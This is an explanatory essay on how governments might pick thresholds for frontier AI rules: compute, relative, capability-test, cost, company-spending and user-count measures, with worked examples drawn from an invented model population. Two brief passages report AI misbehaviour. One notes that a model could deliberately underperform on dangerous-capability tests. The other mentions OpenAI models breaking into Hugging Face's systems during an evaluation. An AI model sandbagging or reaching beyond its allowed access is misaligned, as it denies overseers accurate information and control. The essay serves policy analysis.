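Hooker disagrees with Heim and Koessler about how much evidence a government needs before it sets a threshold. Hooker wants scientific support for the chosen number, including an account of which risks it would reduce. Heim and Koessler think uncertainty is a reason to examine models above the threshold, since regulators impose duties on these models because they might be dangerous. On that view, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP only requires danger to be more common above the line than below it. Risk doesn't have to jump at that point, just as a speed limit of 50 doesn't assume that driving at 51 is suddenly unsafe.

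This answers part of Hooker's objection. A threshold can be justified even if risk doesn't jump at that level, but a government still needs a reason to choose 10^25 FLOP over 10^24. The choice depends on how many dangerous models each threshold would miss and how many harmless ones it would include.

Heim and Koessler also disagree with Hooker about whether compute should be the first filter. They would apply it first and test capability afterwards. Hooker would rank models from the start on an index of several measures, using tests for whatever risks the government cares about. The index would find some dangerous models that used little compute, but someone would first have to run those tests on every model, or at least on a great many.

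### The two errors of a filter

A filter can flag a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. The table shows an invented population of 440 models. A model counts as "dangerous" if thorough testing would find an ability that needs extra safeguards.

| Training compute | Models released each year | Dangerous in year one | Dangerous in year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | 300 | 0 | 6 |
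| 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | 100 | 2 | 20 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Over 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Training methods become ten times as efficient between year one and year three, or roughly three times as efficient each year. So each group of models in year three is as likely to be dangerous as the group above it was in year one, and all the largest models are dangerous.

| Threshold | Harmless models included, year one | Dangerous models missed, year one | Harmless models included, year three | Dangerous models missed, year three |
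|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 8 | 0 | 50 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 26 | 2 | 6 | 26 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 124 | 0 | 86 | 6 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in year one covers six more dangerous models and 24 more harmless ones, or four harmless models for each dangerous one. Lowering it again to 10^24 covers only two more dangerous models and 98 more harmless ones, or 49 for each. Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on what the law requires of the models above it. Requiring 49 unnecessary short reports may be acceptable to find one dangerous model, but banning even four harmless models for each dangerous one may be too many.

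By year three, the 10^25 threshold includes fewer harmless models but misses 13 times as many dangerous ones. Lowering it to 10^24 now adds only four harmless models for each extra dangerous one, the same ratio as lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 in year one.

The example assumes that a given ability stays equally dangerous. If hospitals, banks and software companies improve their defences, some abilities that count as dangerous in year one may be harmless by year three. Heim and Koessler therefore treat algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall.

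### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A law could set its threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, rather than at a fixed number. Heim and Koessler think the EU AI Act already leans towards a relative threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. In 2024 they classed 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP as the frontier and 10^24 to 10^25 as below it. The EU's threshold hasn't changed since then, but it is now a fiftieth of the compute used in the largest known run.

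Hooker prefers a percentile, such as the top 5 to 10% of models released in a year. Regulators could rank biological models separately, so that language models didn't crowd them out. The EU also uses a relative threshold for poverty, counting people as at risk if their income is below 60% of the median.

Relative thresholds keep a regulator's workload steady, but they select models by rank rather than by danger. In the invented population, a 5% rule would select 22 models in both years, although the number of dangerous ones rises from 16 to 60. It would also select 22 if none were dangerous. The result also depends on which models the regulator counts. If developers released another 440 tiny models, the same rule would cover 44 models without any change at the frontier. A developer planning a training run couldn't be sure whether the model would be covered, because that would depend on what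 competitors did.

### Capability tests

Tests for dangerous abilities measure most directly what regulators care about, but they happen late and are easier to game. Small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A company could choose easy tests, or a model could deliberately underperform.

Ball and Ramakrishnan see a worse problem with a law that applies only to models with known dangerous abilities, which is that a company can stay outside it by not looking for those abilities. If companies stopped looking, the public would lose its main source of information about them, since companies do most of the testing. Using compute to decide who must test avoids this, because a developer can't escape the duty by staying ignorant.

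A broad capability index would be harder for developers to game by choosing easy tests, but it can miss narrow abilities. Effective compute also depends on the choice of test. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation until researchers agree on how to measure it.

### The cost of a training run

The $5.6 million training cost that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model shows how little a cost figure can include. DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and the cost of buying chips. If the run was 10 to 23% of DeepSeek's spending on R&D compute, as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, that spending totaled $25 million to $58 million, excluding salaries.

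Even the estimated cost of one run depends heavily on assumptions. Heim and Koessler put a 10^26 FLOP run at $70 million, using a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. At $2 an hour, with each chip running at 35% of its 16-bit peak, the same run costs about $160 million. SB 1047's $100 million cost test would have covered the run only at the higher estimate. Most of the gap comes from the assumed chip speed, since the $70 million figure implies that each chip sustains about 7.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 72% of an H100's 16-bit peak or 36% of its 8-bit peak.

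A fixed cost threshold also lets larger training runs fall below it as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of FLOP a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in a little over four years, and a threshold fixed at $100 million would no longer cover it.

### Regulating companies instead of models

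Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build frontier models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. They compare AI companies with banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if the bank makes a mistake. By contrast, what a drugmaker does after a medicine leaves the factory doesn't make that medicine riskier.

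This approach would cover risks that a model threshold misses, such as a company failing to protect its training methods from foreign spies, as well as small but capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, though it could beat many frontier models at coding and maths. They also ask what should happen if a company's largest model invents a better training method and the company uses that method to build a smaller model below the threshold. If the law covers the company, nobody has to decide whether the smaller model is covered because the larger one is.

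Legislators, by contrast, narrowed SB 53 by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, according to the California State Assembly.

The main weakness of a spending test is that it can miss a small company that builds an important model. On the higher estimate of DeepSeek's costs, the compute to develop V3 five times in a year would cost less than $300 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts prepared at the governor's request, uses DeepSeek as its example when it advises against general measures of company size. Such measures can also cover a huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid this second problem by counting only spending on AI research.

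Spending is hard to hide from an auditor, but accountants can record it in different ways. If a company buys $2.7 billion of chips for research and spreads the cost over three years, it records $0.9 billion a year and stays below the threshold. If it records the whole cost at once, it is far above the threshold in the first year and may be below it in the next two. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators might need to adjust the figure they propose.

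Revenue, which SB 53 uses, is easier to audit than research spending but even further from the risk.

### Counting users

The number of users is a good guide to how many people an accident could affect. It is also some guide to misuse, because a larger group will probably include more criminals. But a single user can do great harm with a sufficiently dangerous model, and a count of users leaves out thieves who steal a model before its release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during an evaluation, so the incident didn't depend on how many public users they had.

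User numbers also become available too late for duties that apply during training. For open-weight models they may never be available, since a developer can't see who is running downloaded copies. The *California Report* suggests collecting data from the websites that distribute models, but a download count doesn't show how many people use each copy.

| Measure | Tracks danger today? | Stays accurate over time? | Hard to game? | Can outsiders check it early? |
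|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Roughly | No, as methods improve | Fairly | Yes, with access to records |
| Threshold that follows the largest runs | Only at the frontier | Follows size, not danger | Fairly | Only if the largest runs are public |
| Capability tests | Best of these | Only with new tests | No | No |
| Cost of one run | Roughly | No, as prices fall | Depends on accounting rules | Partly |
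| Company's AI research spending | Weakly | For some years | Fairly | Yes, with audited accounts |
| Number of users | For accidents | Fairly well | Not for open weights | No |

These are rough judgements. Heim and Koessler compared 11 measures, in what they call a first pass, and also found none that was best in every respect.

### Combining measures

A law can combine two measures with "and" or "or". Suppose each measure catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly includes 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If the law covers only models that cross both thresholds, it catches 64% of the dangerous models and includes 1% of the harmless ones. If it covers models that cross either threshold, it catches 96% and includes 19%. In practice the gains from "or" would be smaller, because companies that use a lot of compute also tend to be rich, so the two measures would often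 miss the same models.

Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports critics' concern that companies will stay just below either threshold. The compute threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer can stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, usually with very little loss of capability.

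Heim and Koessler's two-stage system is also an "and" rule for its strictest duties, because a model must exceed the compute threshold and then show dangerous abilities in tests. The tests can correct the first kind of error by exempting harmless models from those duties. They can't correct the second kind, because the system doesn't test models below the threshold. It therefore needs another way to catch dangerous models there. In the EU, the Commission can put a model in the highest-risk class on other grounds, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that the threshold misses. This only works if someone notices the model, but it lets regulators keep the compute threshold fairly high without ignoring everything below it.

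### How far researchers agree

The *California Report* concludes that compute thresholds shouldn't be used alone and that, if governments use them at all, they may work best as an easily applied first filter. It recommends choosing a measure that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to protect start-ups could exempt small companies, while one meant to prevent misuse could rely on tests of the relevant abilities. The report also recommends that governments be able to change both the measure and the threshold's value.

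More than 60 people and organisations commented on a draft of the report. Those who discussed compute thresholds all acknowledged significant flaws, but some considered the thresholds necessary and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) also finds "a clear lack of consensus" in the research literature. Some researchers favour well-designed compute thresholds, some want governments to avoid them, and others would use them only alongside measures more closely related to risk.

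The first and last of these groups are closer than their labels suggest. Bommasani puts Heim and Koessler in the first, but they too reject using compute alone. The remaining disputes are mostly practical, such as how many dangerous models fall below a given threshold and whether anyone can test for them cheaply. California's law hasn't settled the matter. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed which companies the rules should cover as one of the choices the state had to make.
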